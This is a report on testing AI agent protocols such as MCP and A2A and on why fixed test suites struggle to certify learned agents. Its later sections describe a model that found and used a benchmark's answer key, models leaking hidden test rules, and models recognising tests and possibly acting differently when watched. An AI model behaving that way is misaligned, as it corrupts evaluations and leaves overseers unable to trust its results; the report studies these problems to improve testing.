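Agent developers had tried something similar around 2000. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards group founded in 1996, defined a language in which every message had a type, such as "request" or "refuse", with a formal meaning. Developers connected their agent platforms at trials in Seoul in 1999 and London in 2001. FIPA's message types standardized more of a message's meaning than A2A does, because an A2A request is usually ordinary text. But FIPA's agents still needed a common vocabulary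 for what they were requesting.

### One request to a tool and one to an agent

MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects a *client* inside an AI application to a *server* that offers tools. The client can request a list of the server's tools, each with a name, a description and an *input schema* that defines the information the tool needs. The application's language model picks a tool from this list.

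Model Context Protocol (2026) published a sample request with the July 2026 specification. The client calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters" and includes the protocol version and its own name. The server runs the search and returns a list of items, such as pieces of text, for the model to read. If the server needs input from the user first, it returns the status "input_required" with a question, and the client repeats the request with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this exchange to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it.

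An A2A exchange starts with the Agent Card that an agent publishes about itself. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes one exchange in detail. The client fetches the card from a standard address, reads where to send messages, and sends the question "What will be the role of agentic protocols in agentic economy?" The server replies "Hello from A2A Agent", the only reply its code can give. The post rightly counts the exchange as a success, because the test was about the connection.

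The post then tries two versions of the client with three set-ups of the server:

| | Server on 0.3 | Server on 1.0, default settings | Server on 1.0, compatibility turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client on 0.3 | Works | Fails | Works |
| Client on 1.0 | Works | Works | Works |

The old client fails before sending a message because version 1.0 moved the server's web address to a different part of the card. A developer has to turn on compatibility in both the card and the server's code. All six tests used the project's own Python library, so they are weak evidence about software that other companies wrote from the specification.

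### How the MCP suite tests a program

Most developers handle protocol messages with a software development kit (SDK), a library for their programming language, instead of writing that code themselves. MCP has ten official SDKs, and a mistake in one can spread to every product built with it, so the project began by testing the SDKs.

The suite resembles the dedicated testers of OSI conformance testing, since it plays the other side of the connection. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* (2025), it tests a server in this order:

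1. The suite connects to the server as a client.
2. It sends test requests and records the replies.
3. It checks the replies against the specification and writes a report.

To make this possible, each SDK's maintainers build an "everything server" with simple, fixed features, such as a tool that says hello and another that returns an image. To test a client, the suite starts a server for one *scenario*, such as signing in to a protected service. It then launches the client with that server's address and records and checks the messages. Carleton (2026), who leads the testing work at Anthropic, notes that scenarios can also simulate attacks.

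Maintainers can list the tests they expect to fail. The automatic check then raises an alarm if any other test fails, or if a listed test starts to pass, so that maintainers have to remove it from the list. A team can therefore run the suite on unfinished software without missing new faults.

### Scores that decide an SDK's tier

In October 2025 Harper and Weinberger (2025), in *SDKs Tiering System*, proposed ranking the SDKs, because developers had no standard way to find out which features each one supported or how quickly its maintainers fixed bugs. The proposal became SEP-1730. (A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is MCP's formal document for a change.) Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets out the current rules, which include these:

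| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| New protocol features | Before the new version's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Critical bugs fixed | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No requirement |

The percentages cover only applicable tests, leaving out experimental features, tests marked as pending, and tests whose correctness someone has formally disputed. A working group can demote a Tier 1 SDK if any test fails continuously for four weeks. No law or contract requires the maintainers to take part, but the official list shows each SDK's tier to developers choosing one.

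*SDK tier assessment CLI and skill* (felixweinberger, 2026) records that the scoring program at first counted only scenarios that produced a results file. Scenarios that crashed produced none, so an SDK without sign-in support could score 4 out of 4 when the correct score was 4 out of 23, or 17%. The final version counts a missing result as a failure.

By July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* listed four SDKs in Tier 1 (TypeScript, Python, C# and Go), two in Tier 2 (Java and Rust) and four in Tier 3 (Swift, Ruby, PHP and Kotlin). The protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports scores behind these tiers. In an August audit, the PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, and it failed 38 of the 39 scenarios that involved signing in. A company could build a sound tool server with the PHP SDK, but a client built with it would probably have trouble with services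 that require signing in.

The Java SDK had a smaller gap of the same kind, passing all 44 checks in its main server suite but only 3 of 4 general client scenarios, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Java SDK Conformance Test Validation Results*. The Ruby SDK has since moved from Tier 3 to Tier 1, and the Model Context Protocol blog reports that it earned a perfect score on both versions of the specification that count.

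### A test for every "MUST"

Specifications use "MUST" for a requirement, "SHOULD" for a strong recommendation and "MAY" for an option. Until 2026, MCP's maintainers could finalize a change to the specification without a test for any of its requirements. SDK developers worked from the text and sometimes learned only from a later test that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently. MCP already required a reference implementation, but it showed only one valid way to read the specification.

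SEP-2484, which the Model Context Protocol project adopted in 2026, closed that gap. A change that affects what the other side of a connection can observe now needs a test scenario before it becomes final, and the reference implementation has to pass that scenario. The change's sponsor, who guides it through review, also checks a *traceability file*, which gives a test or a reason for having none for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT.

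One change in the July 2026 version shows how this works. When a user signs in, the sign-in server gives the client a code to exchange for access. Under the change, the server should state its identity along with the code, and the client must check that identity before using the code. The file therefore needs a row for each rule. A test server could send a code with the wrong identity to test whether the client uses it. A client that used the code would fail, while a sign-in server that left out its identity would only get a warning.

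Some requirements cannot be tested from outside, such as what an application shows its user. A sponsor may exclude these, but under the rule, a change with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions deserves a closer look. Sponsors leave review of the test code to the test suite's maintainers, so a complete file could still contain weak tests.

If a test and the specification disagree, the specification takes precedence and the test needs to be fixed. An implementer who thinks a test is wrong can dispute it, and the test doesn't count towards SDK tiers until the maintainers settle the question. Anyone can run the suite on any implementation, whereas Apache Harmony had no such right to run Sun's Java tests or to dispute them.

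The version dated 28 July 2026 was the first to require these tests, according to Carleton. It was also a large change, removing the exchange that had opened every earlier MCP connection. All four SDKs then in Tier 1 supported it on the day of release. The test requirement does not apply to changes finalized before it took effect, so older parts of the specification may still have gaps in test coverage.

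### Sending one message through every A2A library

A2A's conformance suite is its Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK). A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* describes a version for A2A 0.3 that separates required tests from optional ones and uses the Agent Card to decide which tests to run. The card serves the same purpose as the questionnaire in OSI testing. The suite tests one agent at a time and grades it on four levels, from non-compliant to full-featured.

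In May 2026, the A2A Project published an Integration Test Kit (ITK) for testing agents built with different SDKs together. The kit tests every ordered pair of agents with a single nested instruction (A2A Project, *ITK*, 2026). Each agent unwraps the outer layer of the instruction, reads the next agent's card and forwards the rest.

With agents built on the Python, Go and TypeScript SDKs, the route could be:

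Python → Go → Python → TypeScript → Go → TypeScript → Python

These six steps cover all six ordered pairs exactly once. A program finds the route with Hierholzer's algorithm, a standard method for using every connection in a network exactly once. Such a route always exists if every agent connects to every other one, because each agent then sends as many messages as it receives. The reply travels back along the chain, and the test program checks the record of the journey. If one link breaks, the whole chain fails, so the kit can also test parts of the route or single pairs.

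The kit repeats the journey over the three ways A2A can carry messages. It also tests whether a client that loses its connection during a task can reconnect, follow the task's progress and then cancel it. The Python and Go projects run the kit on proposed code changes and every night, and a public dashboard shows the overnight results.

When the kit appeared, it had agents for released SDK versions in only two languages, Python and Go, although the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes SDKs in five languages as ready for production. Java and .NET had placeholders, and Rust had nothing. Tests of error handling and dedicated tests of Agent Cards were still listed as future work. The agents also come from a single project, so they are less independent than products from separate companies.

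### What happens on live servers

A good SDK does not guarantee that the servers built with it follow the protocol. In the conference talk *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, Dreyer (2026) reported that only 6% of 41,924 MCP servers met every requirement checked, while 9% failed one check and 85% failed at least two. Dreyer works for Arcade, which sells services for running MCP servers and so benefits from concern about faulty ones. The measure is also strict, because a server fails if it breaks a single rule. Two of the most common failures concerned rules that became compulsory only in November 2025, so some of those servers may have followed the rules in force when they were built.

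The figures for individual tools are harder to dismiss. About 20% of the 218,410 tools had a missing or empty input schema, so a language model has to guess what information the tool needs. Dreyer blames development libraries that accept faulty definitions without warning. Three of these libraries account for 73% of the servers, so fixing them would improve most future servers. At the time of the talk in April, the official suite had no tests for the most common failures. Dreyer recommended a test for every requirement, and SEP-2484, proposed a few days before the talk, now requires this for new changes.

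Dreyer also wants clients to refuse faulty servers, much as browsers began warning users about unencrypted websites. Thomson and Schinazi recommend the same strictness, but it is hard for one company to adopt alone.

*a2a-compliance* (UltraSkye, 2026), which describes a tool for checking live agents, says that A2A's maintainers reported "near zero" compliance among real endpoints. It cites issue 1755 in the project's public tracker but gives no sample size, date or method. Anyone can usually open an issue in a public tracker, so the citation alone does not show that the maintainers measured compliance. The claim also helps promote the tool.

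In a separate count in July 2026, API Evangelist (2026) looked for Agent Cards on every web host in a large catalogue of companies' programming interfaces. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, only 65 providers, about 0.3%, served a card. Ten of the 65 cards (15%) passed every structural check for A2A 1.0, and 14 more nearly passed. Some of the others may have been valid cards for version 0.3, which has a different layout.

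"Near zero" therefore describes the share of providers that offer a public A2A agent better than the share of cards in the correct format. But the count doesn't cover agents on private company networks. An agent with a correct card may also fail to answer properly, so full compliance could still be much lower than 15%.

### An event for identity and permission

The test suites check one product, or a set of libraries from one project. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for signing in across websites, organised the first large event for connecting MCP products from different vendors. The event focuses on whether a company can know which agent is making a request and what that agent may do, including when it accesses another organisation's systems.

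Suppose an employee's AI assistant needs a file from the company's own server and another from a supplier's. OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* tests the steps this requires:

1. The assistant identifies itself to the company's authorization server by giving a web address. The server reads the description at that address and can refuse an agent the company has not approved. (This is the CIMD flow, for Client ID Metadata Document.)
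2. The assistant receives a *token*, a digital pass with limited permissions, and shows it to the company's MCP server. That server must turn away requests without one.
3. For the supplier's file, the assistant asks its own company's identity provider for a signed statement about the employee.
4. The supplier's authorization server checks the statement and issues its own token, so the employee doesn't have to sign in again. (Steps 3 and 4 form the EMA flow, for Enterprise Managed Authorization.)

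A participant takes at least one of five roles: MCP client, MCP server, authorization server, identity provider, or gateway, which acts as both client and server. Two companies test the first two steps together, and three test the supplier's part. The vendors run the tests themselves, and each fills in a table about its partners' products, never its own. It ticks features that worked, leaves a blank for features that both products support but that failed, and writes "unable to test" for features its own product lacks.

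The organisers accept the tables only if the partners agree:

| One partner's entry | The other's entry | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Tick | Tick | Yes |
| Blank | Blank | Yes |
| Blank | Unable to test | Yes |
| Tick | Blank or unable to test | No |

This prevents a vendor from claiming a success that its partner denies, but a disputed test stays out of the results unless the partners resolve it.

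In the summary tables, a product gets a tick for a feature if even one partner confirmed it. In the plan's invented example, the client SuperIDE and the authorization server MegaIDP fail one sign-in method together, but MegaIDP's final table has a tick for it because other clients succeeded. A customer who uses SuperIDE would need the individual tables to see this failure. The Foundation intends to publish those tables after the event, and publishing them with products named would make the event much more open than ETSI's Plugtests or a health Connectathon.

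Participation was free and open to all. Companies had to commit by 10 August 2026 and show at least one successful test with a partner by 16 October. They could add more tests until the Gartner identity summit, a conference for corporate buyers, opened in Las Vegas on 7 December. The Foundation and Gartner planned to present the results there between 7 and 9 December. Successful participants could apply to demonstrate their products to the audience, an incentive much like the one that drew exhibitors to Interop.

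A company needs only one tick to succeed, but committing carries some risk because the official results include every committed company's name and logo alongside its table.

### What a permitted agent can still get wrong

None of these tests involves a decision by a language model. The MCP suite calls a tool that returns a greeting, the ITK's agents forward an instruction without having to interpret it, and the OpenID event checks tokens. This makes the tests easy to repeat and their failures easy to diagnose, but it also means that two agents could pass all of them and still interpret the same signal in opposite ways, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did in the light game.

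Suppose a customer's agent asks an airline's agent on a Wednesday for "the Friday flight", meaning the one that week, and the airline's agent books the one a week later. The exchange would pass a conformance test because the Agent Card is valid, the token covers bookings, and every message follows the specification. An agent that misuses a permission it has would also pass.

MCP's way of asking the user a question has a similar limit. A test can confirm that the question reaches the user and the answer returns, but the specification cannot list every situation in which a sensible agent would ask.

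Permissions can still limit the damage. If the airline's agent is allowed to reserve a seat but not take payment, the mistake leads to a cancelled reservation instead of a lost fare. A host that wanted to test how agents from different developers behave together could run the protocol suites first, as ETSI recommends for other products. A wrong booking would then more likely be due to the agents than to the messages between them.

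## 2025 to 2026: Whether fixed tests can certify an agent that varies

Certification assumes that an unchanged product that passes a test today will pass it again tomorrow. Engineers rarely had to state this assumption, but learned agents break it. Researchers have also found other reasons to doubt that a fixed test suite can certify these agents.

### Different results from the same request

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 191 tasks, which included web research and airline customer service. Where they could, they set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Results still differed between runs, partly because busy servers do the arithmetic in slightly different ways.

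The study measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. No model was more than modestly consistent. Over two years of new releases, accuracy rose but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also changed the results. The study covered only two sets of tasks, and the same models might have behaved differently with other software around them.

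This is a problem for any scheme that requires a product to pass every compulsory test. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time on each of 100 tests. Its chance of passing them all in one attempt is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the rules allow unlimited retests, as the Wi-Fi Alliance's do, its chance of being certified within three attempts is about 75%, even though the agent has not improved.

### Three thousand clean runs

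Testers can run each test many times, but rare failures need a great many runs. If an agent fails at a rate p and the runs are independent, its chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent passes all n runs of a test, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred clean runs show only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,740 runs if one of them fails.

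*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same rule to public tests of harmful behaviour. Passing all 520 prompts in a test shows only that a model's failure rate is below 0.57%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on a suite of 313.

When agents work in pairs, each ordered pair needs its own 3,000 conversations. Twenty agents make 380 ordered pairs, so a single scenario needs 1.14 million conversations. Each new version of one agent affects 38 of those pairs and requires another 114,000 conversations. If all 20 developers release four versions a year, that scenario requires about 9 million conversations a year.

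The cost depends heavily on the task. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, but its own 7,605 experimental runs cost only $227, or about three cents each. At those prices, the first 1.14 million conversations would cost roughly $34,000 to $17 million, before paying anyone to judge them. An industry could afford to test one simple scenario thoroughly, but not hundreds of complex ones.

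The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent, which repeats of one task may not be. For example, 3,000 conversations about a flight on "3 April" would never reveal that an agent misreads "03/04". *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how developers report results. One developer reported repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, so neither count can simply be treated as a number of independent trials.

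### No answer key for a conversation

A tester also needs to know what counts as a correct result. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent may give several equally acceptable answers to one request, and that what is acceptable can depend on who is asking. They add that testers have no widely accepted way to tell when a test suite covers enough. MCP's maintainers can write a test for every MUST in the specification, but nobody has a comparable list of requirements for an agent negotiating over a hotel room.

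Companies can also give the same words different meanings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "semantic divergence" and gives field names, status flags and units as examples. Mismatched units caused the loss of the Mars orbiter.

Even in programming, where answers are easier to check, test writers make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from a widely used set of 500. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the task, so correct programs that used another name failed. Sun's Java tests had a similar fault when they relied on behavior specific to Sun's own program. OpenAI chose the 138 because one of its models often failed them, so the share of flawed problems in the whole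 set is probably lower. Still, the flawed problems found make up at least 16% of the 500. Rabanser and colleagues had to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of their benchmarks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

Davidson and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on fixed protocols. They say that nobody can define a protocol in advance for every situation in which agents will meet, or enforce one on agents controlled by other parties, so agents will have to work out how to communicate as they go. The first point applies equally to test suites, since testers can only write scenarios that somebody has thought of. The second is less general. Mobile operators and the Bluetooth SIG did enforce specifications on other companies' products, but they controlled something those companies needed.

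### Public tests end up in training data

Browser makers can publish their tests because an engineer who wants to pass one has to build the feature. A language model may instead have seen the answer during training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a coding benchmark after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of the original problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, its reasoning used its knowledge of the software's release notes to identify a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted.

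*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In one task, an agent had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, and hidden tests checked the range of each voice. The instructions did not mention ranges, but when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. While solving tasks normally, it produced what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

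The researchers also compared models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on slightly altered versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may have been harder, which would explain some of the drop, but the changes were small, so familiarity with the originals probably explains much of it.

An agent with web access can find a test's answers online even if it never trained on them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that came across test questions or their answers while searching. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

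### Models that recognise a test

In that incident, the model had worked out that it was being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models distinguish tests from real use at rates well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its models' internal activity showed signs of test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and under 1% of real conversations.

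Recognition matters if it changes behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the difference as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like settings and P_D is how often it occurs in realistic ones. They prove that an average over both settings cannot reveal this difference. Suppose agent A asks before paying in every test and never in real use, while agent B asks half the time everywhere. If a tester runs equal numbers of test-like and realistic conversations and publishes only the average, both agents score 50%. Adding runs makes that average more precise but doesn't separate A from B.

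Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, but also one that found at most small effects on the answers of open models. Testers also can't rely on a model to mention its suspicions. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned them only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

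Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a § sign to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, without mentioning testing in its reasoning. They then tried three families of techniques for predicting the sign from the model's internal activity, and none was reliable. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model being assessed mentioned being tested too often for the results to be trustworthy.

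Agents that behave differently when tested are probably less of a problem for interoperability tests than for safety tests. An agent that misreads a date by mistake will misread it in a test as well. But an agent might check an ambiguous order more carefully when it suspects a test, and a host that tested for collusion would have to take the problem seriously.

### Changes after the certificate

A phone maker that updates certified software can usually tell which test results are out of date, but an agent's developer often can't. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 about Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25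 words or fewer. The underlying models sold to other developers had not changed.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The 25-word instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop. Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems customers reported in its own use or evaluations. By April, Claude Code was somewhat different from the product that a certificate issued in February would have described.

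*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model from the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the same model name through ten documented releases in 19 months. Six of the nine companies also had contract terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, so a tester who suspected a change might hesitate to check.

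*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the services. These changes are statistical inferences, because the researchers had no record of real changes to check them against. A smaller study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests an unannounced change. Because an agent's output varies, a single failure could just as easily be chance.

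### How far the replies go

Researchers and developers have proposed several ways to deal with these problems, and each solves only some of them:

| Reply | Results vary | No answer key | Leaked tests | Recognised tests | Later changes | Too many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical pass marks | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Hidden or regenerated scenarios | No | No | Mostly | No | No | No |
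| Rotating panel of partners | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Testing properties of single agents | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Hard limits at the protocol layer | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Retesting after updates | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

The entries for hard limits apply only to the behaviour that the limit controls.

### Pass marks with a margin of error

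Varying results rule out a simple pass or fail after one run, but a scheme can set a required success rate instead. Bhardwaj proposes three verdicts based on a confidence interval, the range in which the agent's true success rate probably lies. With a pass mark of 90%, 100 runs could give these results:

| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 93.0% to 99.4% | Pass |
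| 92 | 85.0% to 95.9% | Inconclusive |
| 80 | 71.1% to 86.7% | Fail |

Unlike in OSI testing, "inconclusive" here means the tester needs more runs. Bhardwaj also uses sequential testing, which checks the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough. This cut the number of runs by 78% in the experiments.

Sequential testing helps less with rare failures. A bad agent may fail early and end the test, but a good one still has to complete about 3,000 clean runs to show that it fails less than once in 1,000. For mistakes that are easy to undo, a host could reasonably use a looser threshold, such as 1 in 100. That takes 300 runs per pair, or 114,000 conversations for 20 agents. The host would need other protection against mistakes that are expensive or permanent.

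### Hidden scenarios and changing partners

Private tests deal with leaks most directly. OpenAI now recommends tests that experts write privately, and Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks that generate new versions of each task, with renamed fields or reordered responses. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases, to compare it with the previous version, and on a fresh set containing new kinds of requests.

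But new scenarios need new answer keys, and even careful people write flawed ones. AI cannot yet write them reliably either. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, built an AI assistant that writes evaluations for agents. Its evaluations ran and gave meaningful results at the first attempt in 65% of cases, against 17.5% for a baseline without its specialised instructions. In one kind of failure, the evaluation treated the agent's own output as the correct answer, so every agent got the same score.

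Secrecy also prevents vendors from challenging a bad test, a right that MCP's maintainers protect. A host could publish each scenario after retiring it, so that developers could contest the verdict and everyone could learn from the mistake. A model could still recognise a test, because even a new scenario can look artificial.

The number of pairs is a separate difficulty. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* considers comprehensive testing infeasible beyond small numbers of agents. A host could instead draw a few partners at random for each new version. Suppose an agent clashes with 2 of 19 possible partners. A panel of four would include at least one of the two with a probability of

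1 − (15 × 14)/(19 × 18) ≈ 39%

If the host drew a new panel for each of four releases in a year, the chance of catching the clash would rise to about 86%. Users would encounter the fault in the meantime, but most faults would not last long, and developers could not tune their agents to a known panel.

Another option is to test each agent in a single set of 3,000 conversations spread across all 19 partners, which cuts the total for 20 agents from 1.14 million to 60,000. A clean result limits the average failure rate across partners but is weaker evidence about each one. An agent that failed 1% of the time with one partner would meet it in about 158 conversations and have a 20% chance of getting through them without a failure. The certificate could therefore claim compatibility only with the market as a whole, not with every product in it.

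### Testing one agent at a time

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes another way to avoid testing every pair of agents. Researchers would measure properties of individual agents and study how each property affects interactions between agents. The paper argues that simulated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma reveal little about how advanced agents will behave, because the games are too simple, models have probably seen them in training, small changes in wording alter the results, and models may recognise them as tests.

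The proposal sorts the properties into five groups: what motivates an agent, how well it models itself and others, how it communicates and keeps commitments, how it treats social norms, and how it behaves strategically. A tester might ask whether an agent keeps a promise when keeping it becomes a disadvantage, or how easily another agent can exploit it. Twenty agents need 20 sets of tests instead of 380, and a tester can measure one property with many different tasks, including ordinary ones that do not look like tests.

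The Foundation had conflicts of interest between agents in mind, but the method would also work for testing how agents handle misunderstandings. A scripted partner could send an agent ambiguous orders and record whether it asks what they mean. This is close to a conformance test, with the partner as the dedicated tester. Testers would have a partial answer key, because asking is sensible in many situations where nobody can specify the right booking.

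Its weakness is that properties measured in single agents may not predict how agents interact. The Foundation acknowledges that its list may omit important properties and that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. GPT-5.2, for example, gave up its safe choice in the light game when told that its partner was a copy. The Foundation therefore still uses simulations to check the predictions. A host that tested only properties would miss any clash that depended on a particular combination of agents.

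### Limits that the agent cannot exceed

Some requirements can be met however the agent behaves. For example, a payment server can refuse any order above $500. The server is ordinary software, so a tester can send it orders for $499, $500 and $501 and expect each to get the same response every time. The limit still works if the model has memorised the test, detects that it is being tested, or changes the next day. It also works with every partner, so it adds no pairs to test.

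This answers part of Davidson and colleagues' objection. A company cannot make another company's agent follow a protocol, but it can set limits on its own account or server without anyone else's agreement.

The limits cover only what somebody can write as a rule. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in their customer service tasks. A $500 limit would not stop a refund of $80 instead of $60. A lower limit would catch more mistakes but stop more legitimate purchases. Limits are therefore better at capping the damage from a failure than at preventing one, and they matter most for the rare, serious failures that would otherwise take thousands of runs to rule out.

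### Retesting when something changes

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for action after an update. A large change in what a system can do or refuses to do would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in its behaviour would require new documentation. If a component changed, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools or the amount of computing the system may use, the company would have to disclose it.

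RADE measures drift as the share of test requests on which the new version chooses a different type of outcome from the old one, such as asking for approval instead of acting. If the outcome type changes on 40 of 1,000 requests, the drift is 4%. When an agent's choices vary between runs, the tester should also run the old version twice. If its two runs differ in outcome type on 35 of the 1,000 requests, the update has probably changed little. The measure also misses changes within one type of outcome, such as booking the wrong Friday.

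Triggers work only if the tests they prompt can catch the problem. A component trigger would have covered the lower reasoning setting and the 25-word instruction in Claude Code, but Anthropic had already tested that instruction and found no problem. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt and releases riskier changes gradually. Abraham and Bucknall warn that companies could tune their systems to the tests a trigger uses, and that rotating or private tests would reduce this but not stop it.

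A host would also have to decide how much retesting each change needs. Under ETSI's rule that a modified product loses its qualified status, an agent whose developer edits the prompt every week would almost never hold a certificate. A short comparison with the previous version would be enough for most edits, while a new model would need a full round. Either way, the certificate would have to name the exact version. Abraham and Bucknall show that this is possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployed model with a code computed from its contents, and an outsider can use the code to confirm that the deployed model is the version someone tested.

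## 2025 to 2026: Who could host cross-developer tests, and who could require them

Hidden scenarios, rotating partners and retests after updates all need an organisation that competing developers trust with unfinished products. No organisation yet appears to test different developers' agents together before release. But developers have begun to let competitors, governments and outside evaluators examine their models.

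### Two companies test each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models protected secret instructions about as well as o3. In tests for invented facts, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

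Each model answered prompts from the other company's tests, so the exercise resembled two conformance tests, with each company's test suite in place of a written standard. It was not cross-play, because no score measured how well a Claude model and an OpenAI model did a task together.

The exchange did not cover unreleased systems either. OpenAI used Claude through the public interface, as any customer could. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested. The exchange could improve later models but not stop a faulty one from reaching customers.

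The tests were also not neutral, though they were not meant to favour either side. For one test, people had looked for conversations that could trick OpenAI's models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. Claude did well, but nobody had searched for its weak points in the same way. OpenAI left out another group of tests because the two companies structure developers' instructions differently. It concluded that more standardisation would make such exercises easier, and that independent evaluators such as the US and UK government institutes are especially useful for this. Anthropic's researchers called the science "new and far from mature", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

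### Governments and an outside evaluator

The government institutes already test together, and their international network published its third joint exercise in July 2025. UK AISI, the British institute, lists participants from eight countries, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, and from the European Commission. Their tests of agents covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

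The aim was to agree on how to test an agent. Such an exercise can show whether two laboratories would judge the same agent alike, which was a problem for GCF's phone laboratories, but not whether two agents would work together.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has come closer to being a shared host. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary, the companies let METR test internal models and read their written reasoning. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but it had no editorial control over the public report. The four competitors therefore accepted the same tester and terms. METR was studying whether a company's agents might deliberately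 cause harm inside that company, so it had no reason to connect one company's agents to another's.

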